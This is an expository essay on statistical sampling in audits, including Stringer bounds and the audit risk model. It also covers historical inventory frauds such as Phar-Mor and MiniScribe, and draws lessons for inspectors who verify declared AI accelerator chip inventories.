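An auditor who finds a false entry can still put an upper limit on p, the share of false entries in the whole record. Gill (1983) sets out the usual reasoning in *The sieve method as an alternative to dollar-unit sampling*. When false entries are rare, the number that turn up in a random sample of n entries very nearly follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events, with an average of np. For each number of false entries x, the auditor looks up the average at which x or fewer would turn up only 5 percent of the time. Dividing this average, called the factor for x, by n gives the upper limit on p.

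| Failures found | Factor at 5% risk | Factor at 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 4.60 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 8.41 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 10.05 |

With 60 draws and no failures, the upper limit is 3.00/60, or 5 percent. With one failure, it rises to 4.74/60, or 7.9 percent. An auditor who follows this rule every time will set the limit too low in at most one case in twenty, whatever the true share of failures is.

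Tables also give lower limits. If 3 of 60 sampled entries fail, the lower limit is 1.4 percent and the upper limit is 12.9 percent, each at 5 percent risk. Which limit matters depends on how the examiner will use the result. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a survey of research up to 1987, contrasts accounting firms with the US Internal Revenue Service. A firm approving an account wants to be sure that the error is no larger than some amount, whereas a tax agency demanding money wants to be sure that it is no smaller. A chip inspector might need both limits, the upper to clear an operator and the lower to justify a penalty.

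### Why ordinary estimates did not suit accounts

Attribute sampling estimates the share of entries that are wrong, but an auditor usually wants to know the dollar value of the wrong entries, since a single large one may be worth more than a hundred small ones.

Survey statisticians already had ways to estimate a total from a sample. An auditor could multiply the average true value of the sampled items by the number of items in the account. However, the items in an account vary so much in size that this estimate is very imprecise. Even if the books contain no errors, different samples give different estimates because they contain different items. Stringer, an auditor at the firm Haskins & Sells, thought this unacceptable and argued that an auditor should reach the same conclusion from every error-free sample of a given size.

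Another method is to scale up the average error in the sample to the whole account. This is more precise, but it can fail because most items have no error. In the survey of research, the median error rate was 2.4 percent of items across 55 audits of customers' debts and 15.4 percent across 26 audits of inventory. Typical rates may well be lower, because the researchers chose accounts with many errors to study their pattern. At 2.4 percent, a sample of 100 items contains two or three errors on average and quite often none. If it contains none, the estimated error and its estimated margin of uncertainty are both zero, which would imply that the auditor is certain about thousands of items nobody has examined.

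The method is also unreliable when a few errors do turn up. The survey reproduces simulations by Frost and Tamura in which 1 percent of the items were overstated and each sample contained 100 items. They calculated a standard 95 percent range for each sample. The true error should have been above the top of that range in 2.5 percent of samples, but it was in 48.5 percent. With samples of 800 items, it was still above the range 14.4 percent of the time. An auditor using this method would approve bad accounts far more often than intended.

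### Treating each dollar as an item

Stringer worked on the problem with Frederick Stephan, a statistician at Princeton University. Haskins & Sells adopted the pair's sampling plan in 1962, according to Tucker (1994), and Stringer described it to the American Statistical Association the following year. Van Heerden had devised a similar procedure in 1961, but American accountants were slow to hear of it. The method became known as dollar-unit or monetary-unit sampling. *A Comparison of Lahiri and Sieve Sampling with Traditional MUS Methods* (Horgan, 1998) reports that by 1988 all twelve national accounting firms in an American study used it to some extent.

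Monetary-unit sampling treats a $10 million account as a population of ten million dollars, each either correct or misstated. The auditor draws dollars at random and uses attribute sampling to calculate an upper limit on the share that are misstated. Multiplying that limit by $10 million gives an upper limit on the account's error in dollars.

The auditor divides the account's total value by the number of draws to get the sampling interval. For $10 million and 60 draws, the interval is $166,667. The auditor picks a random starting dollar within the first interval and then selects every 166,667th dollar after it. If the start is dollar 100,000, the next two are dollars 266,667 and 433,334. The auditor keeps a running total down the list of items to find the one that contains each selected dollar. The auditor then checks that whole item, because a single dollar of a pallet of goods can't be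 checked separately.

Suppose the list begins with these six items.

| Item | Recorded value | Running total | Chance of selection | Selected with this start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40,000 | $40,000 | 24% | No |
| B | $90,000 | $130,000 | 54% | Yes |
| C | $20,000 | $150,000 | 12% | No |
| D | $150,000 | $300,000 | 90% | Yes |
| E | $10,000 | $310,000 | 6% | No |
| F | $180,000 | $490,000 | Certain | Yes |

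An item's chance of selection is its recorded value divided by the interval. Item D is 15 times as likely to be selected as item E. Item F is larger than the interval, so it will contain a selected dollar wherever the auditor starts. Auditors usually remove such items before sampling, check all of them, and add any errors to the final result separately.

This suits an auditor worried about inflated figures, because a client can overstate a large item by more than a small one. It also makes good use of a limited number of visits. Horgan gives 30 to 100 as the usual sample size, and a simple random sample of items that small could easily miss most of the valuable ones.

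### Choosing the dollars unpredictably

Gill calls selection at a fixed interval "popular but very dangerous". If errors recur in the list at the same spacing as the interval, the auditor may find nearly all of them or none, depending on the starting point. The usual factors do not allow for this. A client who has the list and knows the interval could also work out roughly where the remaining selections will fall after seeing which items the auditor asks for first. An inspector who might be facing a cheat should not use a fixed interval, or should at least keep the selection secret until the moment of checking.

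In cell sampling, the auditor divides the running total into the same intervals but draws a new random dollar in each one, so knowing one selection helps very little in predicting the next. Another variant, sieve sampling, dates to work by the Dutch accountant C. Rietveld in 1955. For each item, the auditor draws a random number between zero and the interval, and selects the item if its recorded value is at least that number. This needs no running total, so an auditor can do it with a pocket calculator.

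Gill proved that the ordinary upper limits remain safe for both methods at any risk up to about 37 percent, provided the auditor counts each selected dollar as either true or false. With sieve sampling, however, the auditor cannot fix the sample size. In one of Horgan's simulations with a target of 100 items, sieve samples ranged from 74 to 125 items, and cell samples from 96 to 100.

### Tainting and the Stringer bound

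Many errors are partial. Suppose a company records a pallet at $50,000 and the auditor finds that it is worth $30,000. The item is overstated by $20,000, or 40 percent of its recorded value. Auditors call this percentage its tainting:

tainting = (recorded value − true value) / recorded value

The auditor treats every dollar in the item as 40 percent false. Goods that do not exist have a tainting of 100 percent.

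Stringer combined the taintings with the factors for attribute sampling. The auditor lists the taintings from largest to smallest as t1, t2 and so on. If F0, F1 and F2 are the factors for zero, one and two failures, the upper bound on the total overstatement is

upper bound = interval × [F0 + t1 × (F1 − F0) + t2 × (F2 − F1) + …]

The first term covers errors the auditor has not seen. It applies even if the sample contains no errors, and it allows for every unseen false dollar being completely false. Each later term adds an amount for an error the auditor found, in proportion to that error's tainting.

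For example, an auditor might test an account with a book value of $10 million, accepting a 5 percent risk and a tolerable misstatement of $500,000, or 5 percent of book value. A clean sample must then put the upper limit on false dollars at no more than 5 percent, which requires 3.0/0.05, or 60 draws, at intervals of $166,667. If all 60 items are correct, the upper limit is 3.0 × $166,667, or $500,000, and the account just passes.

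Now suppose that 59 items are correct and the other is 40 percent overstated. The calculation becomes

$166,667 × [3.00 + 0.40 × (4.74 − 3.00)] = $166,667 × 3.696 = about $616,000

(An auditor who rounds the factor for one failure up to 4.75 gets $617,000.) The bound is above the tolerable misstatement, so the account fails. The item's recorded value does not appear in the calculation. A $5,000 item overstated by 40 percent has the same effect as a $150,000 item overstated by 40 percent, because the smaller item had a much smaller chance of selection and so represents many more items like it.

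| Errors found in 60 draws | Upper bound on overstatement |
|---|---|
| None | $500,000 |
| One item 40% overstated | $616,000 |
| One item 100% overstated | $790,000 |
| One item 100% and another 40% overstated | $894,000 |

Failing means only that the evidence is too weak to rule out an error above $500,000, not that the account is wrong by $616,000. Each draw represents $166,667 of the account, so the best single estimate from one 40 percent error is 0.40 × $166,667, or about $67,000. The auditor usually responds by extending the sample, asking the client to correct the account, or checking everything.

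Under a plan with 60 draws, an account fails if the sample contains even a small error. Suppose only $100,000 of the $10 million is false, a fifth of what the auditor would tolerate, and the false items are entirely false. The chance that 60 draws hit at least one false dollar is 1 − 0.99^60, or 45 percent, so almost half of such acceptable accounts would fail. An auditor who wants to be able to pass an account after finding one wholly false item needs 4.74/0.05, or 95 draws. The same account would then fail about 25 percent of the time. A chip inspector who expects some honest mistakes in an operator's list would also need a larger sample, or would have to treat many operators as suspects.

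### How cautious the bound is

Stringer's formula was a practical invention without a mathematical proof. According to the survey of research, nobody had explained it satisfactorily, even informally. For decades auditors relied on simulations, in which researchers create accounts with known errors, draw thousands of samples and count how often the bound is at least as large as the true error. At 95 percent confidence, this should happen in at least 95 percent of samples.

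*Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing* (Berger, Chiodini and Zenga, 2020) found that the Stringer bound covered the true error in 98 to 100 percent of samples, above the intended 95 percent, in most tests with overstatements only. The bound can therefore be much higher than necessary. In one test, 2 percent of the items were overstated, each by between 10 and 30 percent, and the samples contained 100 items. The Stringer bound averaged 3.89 times the 95th percentile of the error estimates, which is roughly the level a well-calibrated bound would reach, so an auditor using it would often have rejected an account with little wrong in it.

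Pap and van Zuijlen eventually proved that the Stringer bound is conservative in very large samples at the confidence levels auditors use. They also found a case in which it falls short of its stated confidence, so it has no general guarantee. In *Modified Stringer bounds*, Pap and van Zuijlen (2000) later examined several proposed replacements and concluded that they generally could not compete with the original.

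They found more merit in an older rule known as "my dollar right or wrong". Under this rule the auditor ignores the tainting and asks whether the dollar drawn is one of the false ones. A dollar drawn from an item that is 40 percent overstated has a 40 percent chance of being false. In the worked case, the bound would be $790,000 if the dollar is false and $500,000 if it is true. Weighted by those chances, the two bounds average $616,000, the same as Stringer's figure. The rule has guaranteed confidence at every sample size, and in large samples its actual confidence is closer to the stated level. Its drawback is that an auditor could find an overstated item and have to score it as correct because of which dollar was drawn.

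This dispute mostly does not arise for a chip inventory, because a listed server is either there or missing, so its tainting is either zero or 100 percent. The Stringer bound then becomes the ordinary upper limit from attribute sampling, with the same guarantee. Partial taintings would occur if the inspector counted a server with some of its accelerators missing as a single item.

### Later attempts at a tighter limit

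Researchers have tried many ways to make Stringer's bound less conservative without losing its protection. In the 1970s Fienberg, Neter and Leitch sorted taintings into 101 classes, from 0 to 100 cents in the dollar, and searched for the largest total error consistent with the number of taintings in each class. Their bound was considerably tighter than Stringer's but hard to compute, and a large IBM computer of the period could handle at most seven errors. Dworin and Grimlund's moment bound of 1984 approximated the distribution of average tainting with a flexible curve. According to Horgan, the firm Arthur Andersen adopted it in place of the Stringer bound.

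Berger and colleagues used empirical likelihood, which starts by giving every sampled item equal weight. For each possible total error, a computer finds the smallest change in the weights that would make the sample agree with that total. The upper bound is the largest total that does not require an implausibly large change. In the test where the Stringer bound averaged 3.89 times the benchmark, the empirical likelihood bound averaged 1.20 times.

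However, the new bound can't be computed from a sample with no errors, because a set of zeros averages zero however it is weighted. About 13 percent of the samples in one group of tests had no errors, and the researchers left them out when calculating how often the bound held. In tests with rare errors that included some wholly false items, the bound covered the true error in only about 86 to 90 percent of samples. An inspector looking for a few missing servers in a long and otherwise accurate list would face similar conditions. The older method is better for that job because it can compute a limit directly from a sample with no errors.

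Some recent work addresses when to stop sampling. The ordinary factors are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. If an auditor fails an account after 60 draws, takes 20 more, checks again, and continues until the account passes, the real risk rises above 5 percent. Hendriks (2021), in *Test Martingales for bounded random variables*, developed tests that keep the risk at its intended level while the auditor continues sampling.

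*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) combines limits of this kind with limits that are certain. Suppose an auditor has checked items recorded at $4 million out of $10 million and found $100,000 of overstatement. If no item can be overstated by more than its recorded value, and none is understated, the total error must be between $100,000 and $6.1 million. The upper figure falls as the auditor checks more of the account, and a complete check gives the exact error. An inspector who became suspicious while checking a sample could use methods like these to extend it, up to a complete check if necessary, without starting again.

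### Items with no recorded value

All of these methods draw the sample from the book record, so they cannot select an item that the record omits, even if the auditor increases the sample from 60 to 600 or checks every entry. An item listed at zero value has no dollars to select, so the auditor has to examine such entries separately.

Monetary-unit sampling can select an understated item, but not often enough, because the chance of selection falls with the recorded value. If goods worth $100,000 are recorded at $10,000 and the sampling interval is $166,667, they have a 6 percent chance of selection instead of the 60 percent they would have at their correct value.

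The upper bound is unreliable in this case too. Stringer's formula depends on taintings between zero and 100 percent, and this item has a tainting of minus 900 percent. To allow for understatements, auditors sometimes subtract them from the bound. When Berger and colleagues tested this adjusted bound on accounts with errors in both directions, it covered the true net error in as few as 68 percent of samples, against an intended 95 percent. Errors in both directions are common in inventory. The survey of research found that inventory errors were overstatements and understatements about equally often, whereas errors in customers' debts were usually overstatements.

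Monetary-unit sampling is therefore a form of book-to-floor test. It is good for detecting goods that a company has invented or overvalued, but it does not test whether the records are complete. A similar scheme that was more likely to select chips with more computing power would have the same limitation, so an inspector enforcing a cap would still need a separate floor-to-book test.

### Sampling risk and the audit risk model

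Even when an auditor draws items at random and examines each one correctly, the sample can be unrepresentative by chance. This sampling risk includes the risk of accepting an account that is badly wrong and the risk of rejecting one that is acceptable. In the worked case, the formula limits the risk of wrong acceptance to 5 percent but does not limit the risk of wrong rejection, which is 45 percent for an account with $100,000 of error.

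Besides testing samples, auditors consider how likely an account is to contain a material error and whether the client's own controls would have caught it. In his 1972 paper, Stringer showed how an AICPA committee proposed to combine these considerations with sampling. A material error goes undetected only if it occurs and the auditor then misses it, so the combined risk is the product of the two probabilities.

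Stringer used X for the unknown risk that a material error would occur without good controls. If the auditor believes the controls remove half of this risk, 0.50X remains. To keep the combined risk at 0.05X, the auditor's tests can have a 10 percent risk of missing the error, since 0.50X × 0.10 = 0.05X. The table below gives Stringer's figures, with approximate numbers of draws added for the $10 million account.

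| Risk removed by the client's controls | Risk left | Risk the auditor's tests may carry | Draws needed if the sample is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00X | 5% | 60 |
| 50% | 0.50X | 10% | 46 |
| 75% | 0.25X | 20% | 32 |
| 80% | 0.20X | 25% | 28 |
| 85% | 0.15X | 33% | 22 |
| 90% | 0.10X | 50% | 14 |

The model lets an auditor who strongly trusts the client's controls reduce the sample from 60 items to 14. The arithmetic is sound, but the figures in the first column are matters of opinion. Stringer conceded this but argued that estimating the parts of a problem separately was still better than guessing at the whole. To support an opinion about controls, auditors test a sample of transactions to see whether staff followed the required procedures. The draft Stringer described would have allowed maximum reliance on controls if the auditor could be 95 percent confident that no more than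 5 percent of transactions violated those procedures, which again requires a sample of about 60 transactions with no violations.

The AICPA put its rules on sampling into Statement on Auditing Standards No. 39 in 1981, and the institute published a detailed guide to it two years later. The corresponding standards today are the PCAOB's AS 2315 and the international ISA 530. In the form that auditors now generally use, the model is

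audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material misstatement arises before any controls apply. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or correct it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's work fails to find it. The auditor assesses inherent and control risk, then chooses how much testing to do to reduce detection risk.

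Stringer listed dishonesty and collusion among the inherent limitations of controls, so an inspector dealing with a possibly dishonest operator can't justify much of the reduction in sample size shown in the table. A cautious inspector would set reliance on controls to zero, assume the operator has a motive to cheat, and use the full sample.

Non-sampling risk is everything else that can go wrong with a test. An auditor may draw a false item and fail to recognise it, misread a document, or use a procedure that cannot reveal the error. For example, writing to every customer on a list of debts will not uncover a customer who is missing from the list. Stringer excluded non-sampling errors from his table, and the factors and bounds exclude them too, so all three depend on the auditor being right about every item examined.

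Random selection does not make the audit evidence reliable. At McKesson, checking every entry for the Canadian drugs against the forged supplier letters would have eliminated sampling risk without exposing the fraud.

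## Faked inventories that passed an audit, 1963 to the 1990s

By the 1960s American auditors had to attend stock counts wherever practicable, and they could use statistics to decide how much to recount. Some companies still reported goods that did not exist. A 1999 study of fraudulent accounts, summarised in Journal of Accountancy's *Ghost Goods* (2001), found that nearly half the cases involved misstated asset values, and that most of those involved overstated inventory.

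Five American companies became the standard examples of faked inventories that passed an audit. All of them claimed more inventory than they had, so their cases concern whether reported inventory exists and have little bearing on hidden chips.

### Salad oil in storage tanks, 1963

Allied Crude Vegetable Oil Refining, run by Tony De Angelis, borrowed against vegetable oil stored in tanks at Bayonne, New Jersey. Its lenders relied on warehouse receipts, in which the warehouse keeper, a subsidiary of American Express, acknowledged holding the oil and promised to deliver it on demand.

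*The Emerging Pattern of Field Warehouse Litigation* (Broude, 1968) explains how such an arrangement, known as field warehousing, worked. A borrower leased part of its own premises to a warehouse company for a nominal rent. The warehouse company fenced off the area and put up signs to show that the goods inside did not belong to the borrower. It issued receipts as goods came in, and the borrower pledged those receipts to a lender. The lender released goods when the borrower repaid part of the loan or replaced the goods with others worth at least as much.

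The custodian on site was nominally an employee of the warehouse company, but he was usually the borrower's own stock clerk, "on leave" from his job, because he knew the goods and the storage routines best. The lender therefore depended on a certificate that looked independent but came from someone with close ties to the borrower.

Suppliers used the receipts too. Procter & Gamble sold oil to Allied outright until the autumn of 1962, when Allied persuaded it to ship the oil to Bayonne and keep it in the tanks under Procter & Gamble's name. Allied paid 20 percent of the price when the oil supposedly arrived and owed the rest as it used the oil.

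When the receipt holders demanded their oil, the warehouse company could not deliver it. It examined the tanks and found a liquid that was mostly "acid soap stock, fish oil and water". The federal judge Robert Carter later put the losses to exporters, brokers, warehouse companies, banks and insurers at more than $100 million.

Procter & Gamble and five other receipt holders sued. The warehouse company admitted that it did not know whether the oil had ever reached the tanks or whether someone had later taken it out. The courts that ruled on Procter & Gamble's claim did not settle how the fraud was done. According to popular accounts, Allied floated a layer of oil on water and pumped oil from tank to tank ahead of the inspectors.

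Either trick would defeat a simple measurement. If a tank holds 38 feet of water with 2 feet of oil on top, an inspector who measures the depth and samples only the surface will record 40 feet of oil, twenty times the true amount. Measuring more tanks the same way would repeat the mistake, so the inspector has to take samples from several depths. If pipes connect the tanks, the inspector also has to seal the valves or measure all the tanks at once, so that the same oil isn't counted more than once.

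Accelerators are easier to check in this respect because they can be told apart by serial number, while gallons of oil are indistinguishable.

The warehouse company had also issued month-end statements showing that the oil was in the tanks. New York's courts disagreed about their value as evidence. The Appellate Division said that the statements were not physical inventories but apparently copies of unverified book entries, and considered them no more reliable than the original receipts. The Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, held that the receipts, statements and account books were conclusive against the company unless it could produce facts to contradict them.

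Both courts found the company liable. The Court of Appeals was deciding who should bear the loss, and for that purpose it was reasonable to hold a warehouse keeper liable for damages on its own receipts, even if the tank was empty. The Appellate Division's view is more useful to an inspector, who needs to know whether the goods are there.

American Express settled with the five other receipt holders. Money could compensate them for the missing oil, but damages from a custodian would not undo the export of a restricted chip.

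The fraud came to light in late 1963, and Allied filed for bankruptcy on 19 November. *The Great Salad Oil Swindle*, a post on the investment blog Crossing Wall Street, says that somebody tipped off American Express, which sent inspectors to the tanks, and that the oil supposedly in storage far exceeded what soybean producers were making. The post is a weak source, but comparing claimed stock with production is a sound check and needs no access to the tanks. An inspector could compare the total number of accelerators that all operators declare with the number the manufacturer has sold.

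### Goods held by an outside custodian

The profession already knew that outside warehouses were a problem. *Better Accounting Through Professional Development* (1952), a collection of conference papers from the American Institute of Accountants, includes papers on the auditor's responsibility for stock in public warehouses, observing inventories in the oil industry, and whether an auditor can detect misrepresented quality. But the 1939 rule still let auditors accept a custodian's letter unless the amounts were significant.

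In 1966 the AICPA issued Statement on Auditing Procedure 37, on goods in public warehouses. The current American standard on inventories still follows its approach. The auditor ordinarily begins by asking the custodian for written confirmation. If the goods are a significant part of current or total assets, the auditor must do at least one of the following as well:

- test how the owner of the goods investigated the warehouse keeper and monitors its performance
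- obtain a report from another independent accountant on the warehouse keeper's controls, or do comparable work at the warehouse
- observe a count of the goods, where practicable and reasonable
- confirm the details of any pledged receipts with the lenders who hold them

The fourth step can expose a borrower who has pledged the same goods twice, but it would have done little at Bayonne, because the lenders there knew only what was on the receipts. A count would have worked if the counters had tested the full depth of the tanks. The first two steps might have raised suspicion earlier, because they concern who employs the custodian and how the custodian knows what is in store.

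GAO's *Outline of Statements on Auditing Standards and Procedures* (1971), written to train the agency's staff, sets out the general principles behind this guidance. Evidence from independent outside sources gives more assurance than evidence from inside the company, and what an auditor learns by direct examination is more persuasive than what the auditor learns indirectly. The Bayonne receipts nominally came from an outside company, but whether they counted as independent evidence depended on what that company's custodian had checked.

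A likely modern counterpart is a colocation company, which runs a data center and rents space, power and cooling to firms that install their own servers there. An inspector checking whether an operator has 2,000 accelerators in a rented hall might begin by writing to that company.

The colocation company is a better witness than the custodian at Bayonne in several ways. It normally controls its own building and employs its own guards, and it has its own business reasons for recording deliveries, access and electricity use. The people who keep those records don't usually work for the operator. But the operator is its customer, and the two may belong to the same corporate group, so the inspector should find out who owns the company and how much of its income comes from that operator.

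The colocation company may also know little about the machines. Staff who let a customer into a locked cage may never see inside the servers, and if the company has an equipment list, it may have copied the list from the customer. A letter confirming 2,000 accelerators would then, like the month-end statements, only repeat the operator's claim under another company's name.

The inspector should therefore ask for facts that the colocation company has observed itself. The company can reliably confirm that the operator rents 40 racks, took delivery of 250 crates in March and used a given amount of electricity each month. These records can show that the declared number is implausible, but not which accelerators are in the racks. The inspector must visit or obtain proof of identity from the chips to establish that. The AICPA study group's 1986 guide includes a specimen letter for confirming inventory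 held by others. An inspector adapting it should add a question about how the custodian knows each answer.

### A staged site visit at ZZZZ Best, 1986

Barry Minkow founded ZZZZ Best, a Californian carpet-cleaning company, as a teenager. By 1986 the company claimed to earn most of its revenue from insurance-funded jobs restoring buildings after fires and floods. It had invented nearly all of those jobs. The fraud involved contracts and revenue, but the auditor still had to determine, as at a stock count, whether something in the client's records existed.

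The auditor, Ernst & Whinney, had contracts, invoices and other documents for the restoration work. It also had confirmation from an insurance adjuster, Tom Padgett, who appeared independent but was one of the conspirators. The firm then asked to see a large job in Sacramento, which seemed the right next step.

There was no such job, so Minkow's associates found a building in the city where other companies were doing construction. They gained access for a weekend under a pretext, put up ZZZZ Best signs and arranged for a guard to greet the visitors as if he knew them. The building and the work the auditor saw were real, but ZZZZ Best had no connection to either.

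A telephone call to the building's owner could have exposed this. But before the visit, the auditor had signed an agreement not to contact the owner, the contractors or the insurers about the job. ZZZZ Best presented the agreement as a matter of confidentiality. For a later visit in San Diego, the company leased an unfinished building and paid contractors to fit out several floors in a hurry.

The fraud unravelled after a *Los Angeles Times* article in May 1987 reported that Minkow's business had overcharged customers' credit cards. Ernst & Whinney resigned in June, and the company filed for bankruptcy in July.

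An operator could try something similar by showing an inspector another tenant's racks. This is harder if the operator has to submit a list of serial numbers before the visit, because racks borrowed at the last minute would contain machines that aren't on it. An operator who planned further ahead could list the other tenant's serial numbers from the start, and checking the machines in the hall would not reveal this. The inspector would need to compare different operators' lists for repeated numbers, or ask the colocation company who rents the racks.

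ZZZZ Best also shows why an inspector should be careful about what to concede in return for access. An operator may have good reasons to ask an inspector not to publish a data center's address or photograph its equipment. But a promise not to ask third parties about the equipment would cut the inspector off from the evidence that the operator does not control.

### Altered counts and borrowed goods at Crazy Eddie

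Crazy Eddie was a chain of electronics shops in and around New York, run by Eddie Antar and members of his family. It went public in 1984. To keep the share price rising, the managers inflated profits, partly by overstating the inventory in shops and warehouses.

The auditors attended counts and kept notes, and the company interfered with both. Sam Antar, Eddie's cousin and the company's finance chief, later said that employees offered to help the auditors, then called out false quantities from high stacks for them to write down. He said managers increased the figures on count sheets after the counts, and some got into papers the auditors had left unattended. The Journal of Accountancy lists altering working papers after hours as a known method of inventory fraud and advises auditors to keep their evidence secure.

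Altering the auditor's papers defeats the later check of the final inventory list. If a shop had 40 televisions but the auditor's copy now shows 140, a final list that also shows 140 will match it.

Crazy Eddie also arranged for suppliers to send it goods that it could count as its own. These were real televisions and stereos in unopened boxes, so an auditor who picked them from the count sheets would have found every one. The company falsely claimed that it owned them or had recorded what it owed for them. To detect this, an auditor has to trace recent deliveries to purchase records and look for goods that leave soon after the count.

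A company can get a similar result by moving its own goods. The American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI) describes how Laribee Wire Manufacturing recorded shipments between its plants as stock at both plants. Its records also placed three times as much inventory in off-site warehouses as the buildings could hold, which could be discovered without counting any wire. An inspector could likewise compare the number of servers declared at a site with the rack space and power available there.

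Crazy Eddie's fraud came out after outside investors took control of the company in November 1987. They counted the stock and found far less than the books showed. The new owners had no reason to defend the old figures, and they controlled the count.

A chip inspector could protect test results more easily than auditors could in the 1980s. The inspector could send a copy of each result to their own office before leaving the room, so that any later change to the local copy would be obvious. The inspector would still have to read the serial numbers in person, or from a device that the operator cannot alter, because sending a copy would not correct a false reading.

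### Bricks in disk-drive boxes at MiniScribe

MiniScribe made computer disk drives in Colorado. Its chairman, Q.T. Wiles, put it under heavy pressure to meet sales targets. A count for the end of 1986 found less stock than the books showed, and managers concealed the shortage instead of recording the loss. Among other things, they broke into trunks holding the papers of the company's auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, and changed the inventory figures.

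The next year the company had to account for the missing goods again. Employees packed bricks into disk-drive boxes, loaded them onto pallets and shipped them out, so that the company had cartons and shipping papers to support its inventory figures. The company also repackaged defective drives and counted them as good stock.

Bricks in sealed cartons can pass several audit steps, because the carton count is right and the labels, records and shipping papers all agree. Even a careful count of every carton would miss the bricks, so somebody has to open some of the cartons. If a fifth of the cartons in a large stack contain bricks, opening 14 at random gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one that does.

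Defective drives are harder to detect, because an auditor who opens the box will find a disk drive and may need to plug it in or bring in a specialist to learn that it doesn't work. An inspector who opens a server case would have the same difficulty, but attestation could largely remove it.

The fraud came out in 1989, after Wiles had resigned and the company's outside directors had commissioned an investigation. MiniScribe went bankrupt soon afterwards.

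### Phar-Mor and the stores the auditors did not visit

Phar-Mor, a chain of discount drugstores based in Youngstown, Ohio, opened its first store in 1982 and had more than 300 by July 1992, with revenue of $2.8 billion. The appeals court opinion in *United States of America, Plaintiff-appellee, v. Michael I. Monus, Defendant-appellant* (Kennedy, 1997) gives the fullest account of how Phar-Mor's president, Michael Monus, and its chief financial officer, Patrick Finn, hid the company's losses.

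In early 1988 Phar-Mor's gross margin, the share of sales left after paying for the goods, began to fall. An investigation found that a supplier, Tamco, had been charging Phar-Mor for more merchandise than it shipped. Tamco belonged to Phar-Mor's parent company, Giant Eagle, which paid Phar-Mor $7 million to settle. The margin kept falling, and when Finn showed Monus the figures in early 1989, Monus told him not to report them to the board.

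Monus changed the weekly margin reports himself for several months, then had Finn do it. From then on they produced two sets of reports, one real and one false, and recorded the difference in a separate account they called the "bucket" or "subledger". At first they offset the losses with payments from suppliers who wanted exclusive rights to stock Phar-Mor's shelves. The subledger also included unauthorised payments, eventually totalling about $8.8 million, from Phar-Mor to a basketball league in which Monus was the majority owner.

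By 30 June 1990 the hidden losses had reached $38.5 million. To cover them in the year-end accounts, Monus and Finn added $200,000 to the inventory of each store they knew the auditors would not visit. At that rate they needed about 193 stores. A year later the subledger had grown to $148 million.

According to the Journal of Accountancy, the auditors observed inventory in only four of the 300 stores and named them months in advance, so managers stocked those four fully and allocated the false inventory to the other 296. The company also issued fake invoices for merchandise, counted some goods twice, and included some goods in stock without recording the debt for buying them.

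The auditors were again Coopers & Lybrand. They visited four stores to observe the inventory count, a procedure the profession had required since 1939, and the goods they saw were really there. But the managers could find out which stores the auditors would visit before deciding where to place the false entries, so the auditors could learn nothing about the other stores from an accurate count at those four.

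The number of stores looks like the main problem, but four could have been enough. Suppose 193 of 300 stores have inflated inventory and an auditor picks four at random. The chance of missing every inflated store is

107/300 × 106/299 × 105/298 × 104/297 = 1.6 percent

An auditor who counted those four stores fully and compared each with its own book figure would very probably have found a problem. But a much larger sample would have made little difference if the managers had known in advance which stores were in it. The $148 million averages $500,000 per store over 296 stores. If the auditors had announced 40 stores instead of four, the managers could have spread it over the remaining 260, at about $569,000 each.

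Random selection works only if the company hands over a book figure for every store, fixed at a given date, before it learns which stores the auditors have picked. Without those figures, Monus and Finn could have waited until even unannounced visits to four stores were over, then added the false inventory to other stores. An inspector checking an operator with many data centers should likewise obtain the complete list for every site before choosing which sites to inspect.

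Sources disagree about how the fraud came out. According to Kennedy, a new controller, Stan Cherelstein, objected to the subledger in late 1991 and secretly recorded a meeting about it in April 1992. Finn went voluntarily to the US Attorney in Cleveland that July. Journal of Accountancy describes a travel agent who received a $75,000 Phar-Mor cheque for the basketball league's expenses and showed it to an investor, who began his own inquiries. Both may have played a part. A stock count did not expose the fraud in either account.

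A jury convicted Monus on all 109 counts, and the appeals court upheld the convictions but sent his sentence back for reconsideration. Investors also sued the auditors. In *Edward J. DeBartolo Corp. v. Coopers & Lybrand* (Ziegler 1996), the trial judge reviewed a jury's verdict against the firm after a five-month trial. He found enough evidence for the jury to conclude that Coopers had been reckless and would have discovered the fraud if it had followed generally accepted auditing standards.

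The firm's witnesses had testified that an audit done to those standards will not necessarily detect a fraud in which managers collude. The judge called the state-law fraud claims an exceedingly close question, and he did not say that he would have reached the same verdict. Better auditing would not have changed the accounts for 1984 to 1986, and the judge also set aside the claims based on them because the investors had not proved that those accounts were materially wrong.

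The size of the fraud is also uncertain. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* reports that earnings were overstated by $985 million over three years, while the subledger stood at about $150 million in December 1991 and was still growing. The two figures may measure different things. Kennedy's subledger figure is the better guide to how much false inventory the managers had to distribute among the stores, because it comes from their own record of the losses they were hiding.

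Some signs of fraud were visible without a store visit. When a company invents inventory, its reported inventory grows faster than its sales, and its shipping costs fall relative to that inventory. Journal of Accountancy says that Phar-Mor was selling goods for less than it paid, and asks how a company could make money that way.

By 1993 the Public Oversight Board, which oversaw the auditing profession, was warning of significant public concern about how well auditors detected management fraud. ABI's *The Auditors Responsibility in the Detection of Fraud* names Phar-Mor, ZZZZ Best and Crazy Eddie among the companies whose frauds had contributed to that concern.

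### Which failures a larger random sample would have caught

In most of these cases the trouble was non-sampling risk, which the usual sample-size formulas leave out. If a share p of the items is false, and the auditor recognises a false item with probability d after drawing it, the chance of getting through n draws without noticing anything is

(1 − p × d)^n

With 5 percent of items false, the results are as follows.

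| Chance of recognising a false item | Chance of noticing nothing in 59 draws | Draws needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.8% | 59 |
| 50% | 22% | 119 |
| 10% | 74% | 598 |
| 0% | 100% | No number is enough |

A larger sample can make up for an inspector who is sometimes careless, but not for a test that every fake is designed to pass. The formula also assumes that each fake drawn gives the inspector an independent chance to recognize it, whereas a trick that works once usually works every time. For example, an auditor who doesn't open boxes will miss every box of bricks in the sample, however many are drawn.

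| Cause of failure | Cases | Would a larger random sample have caught it? | What the auditor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
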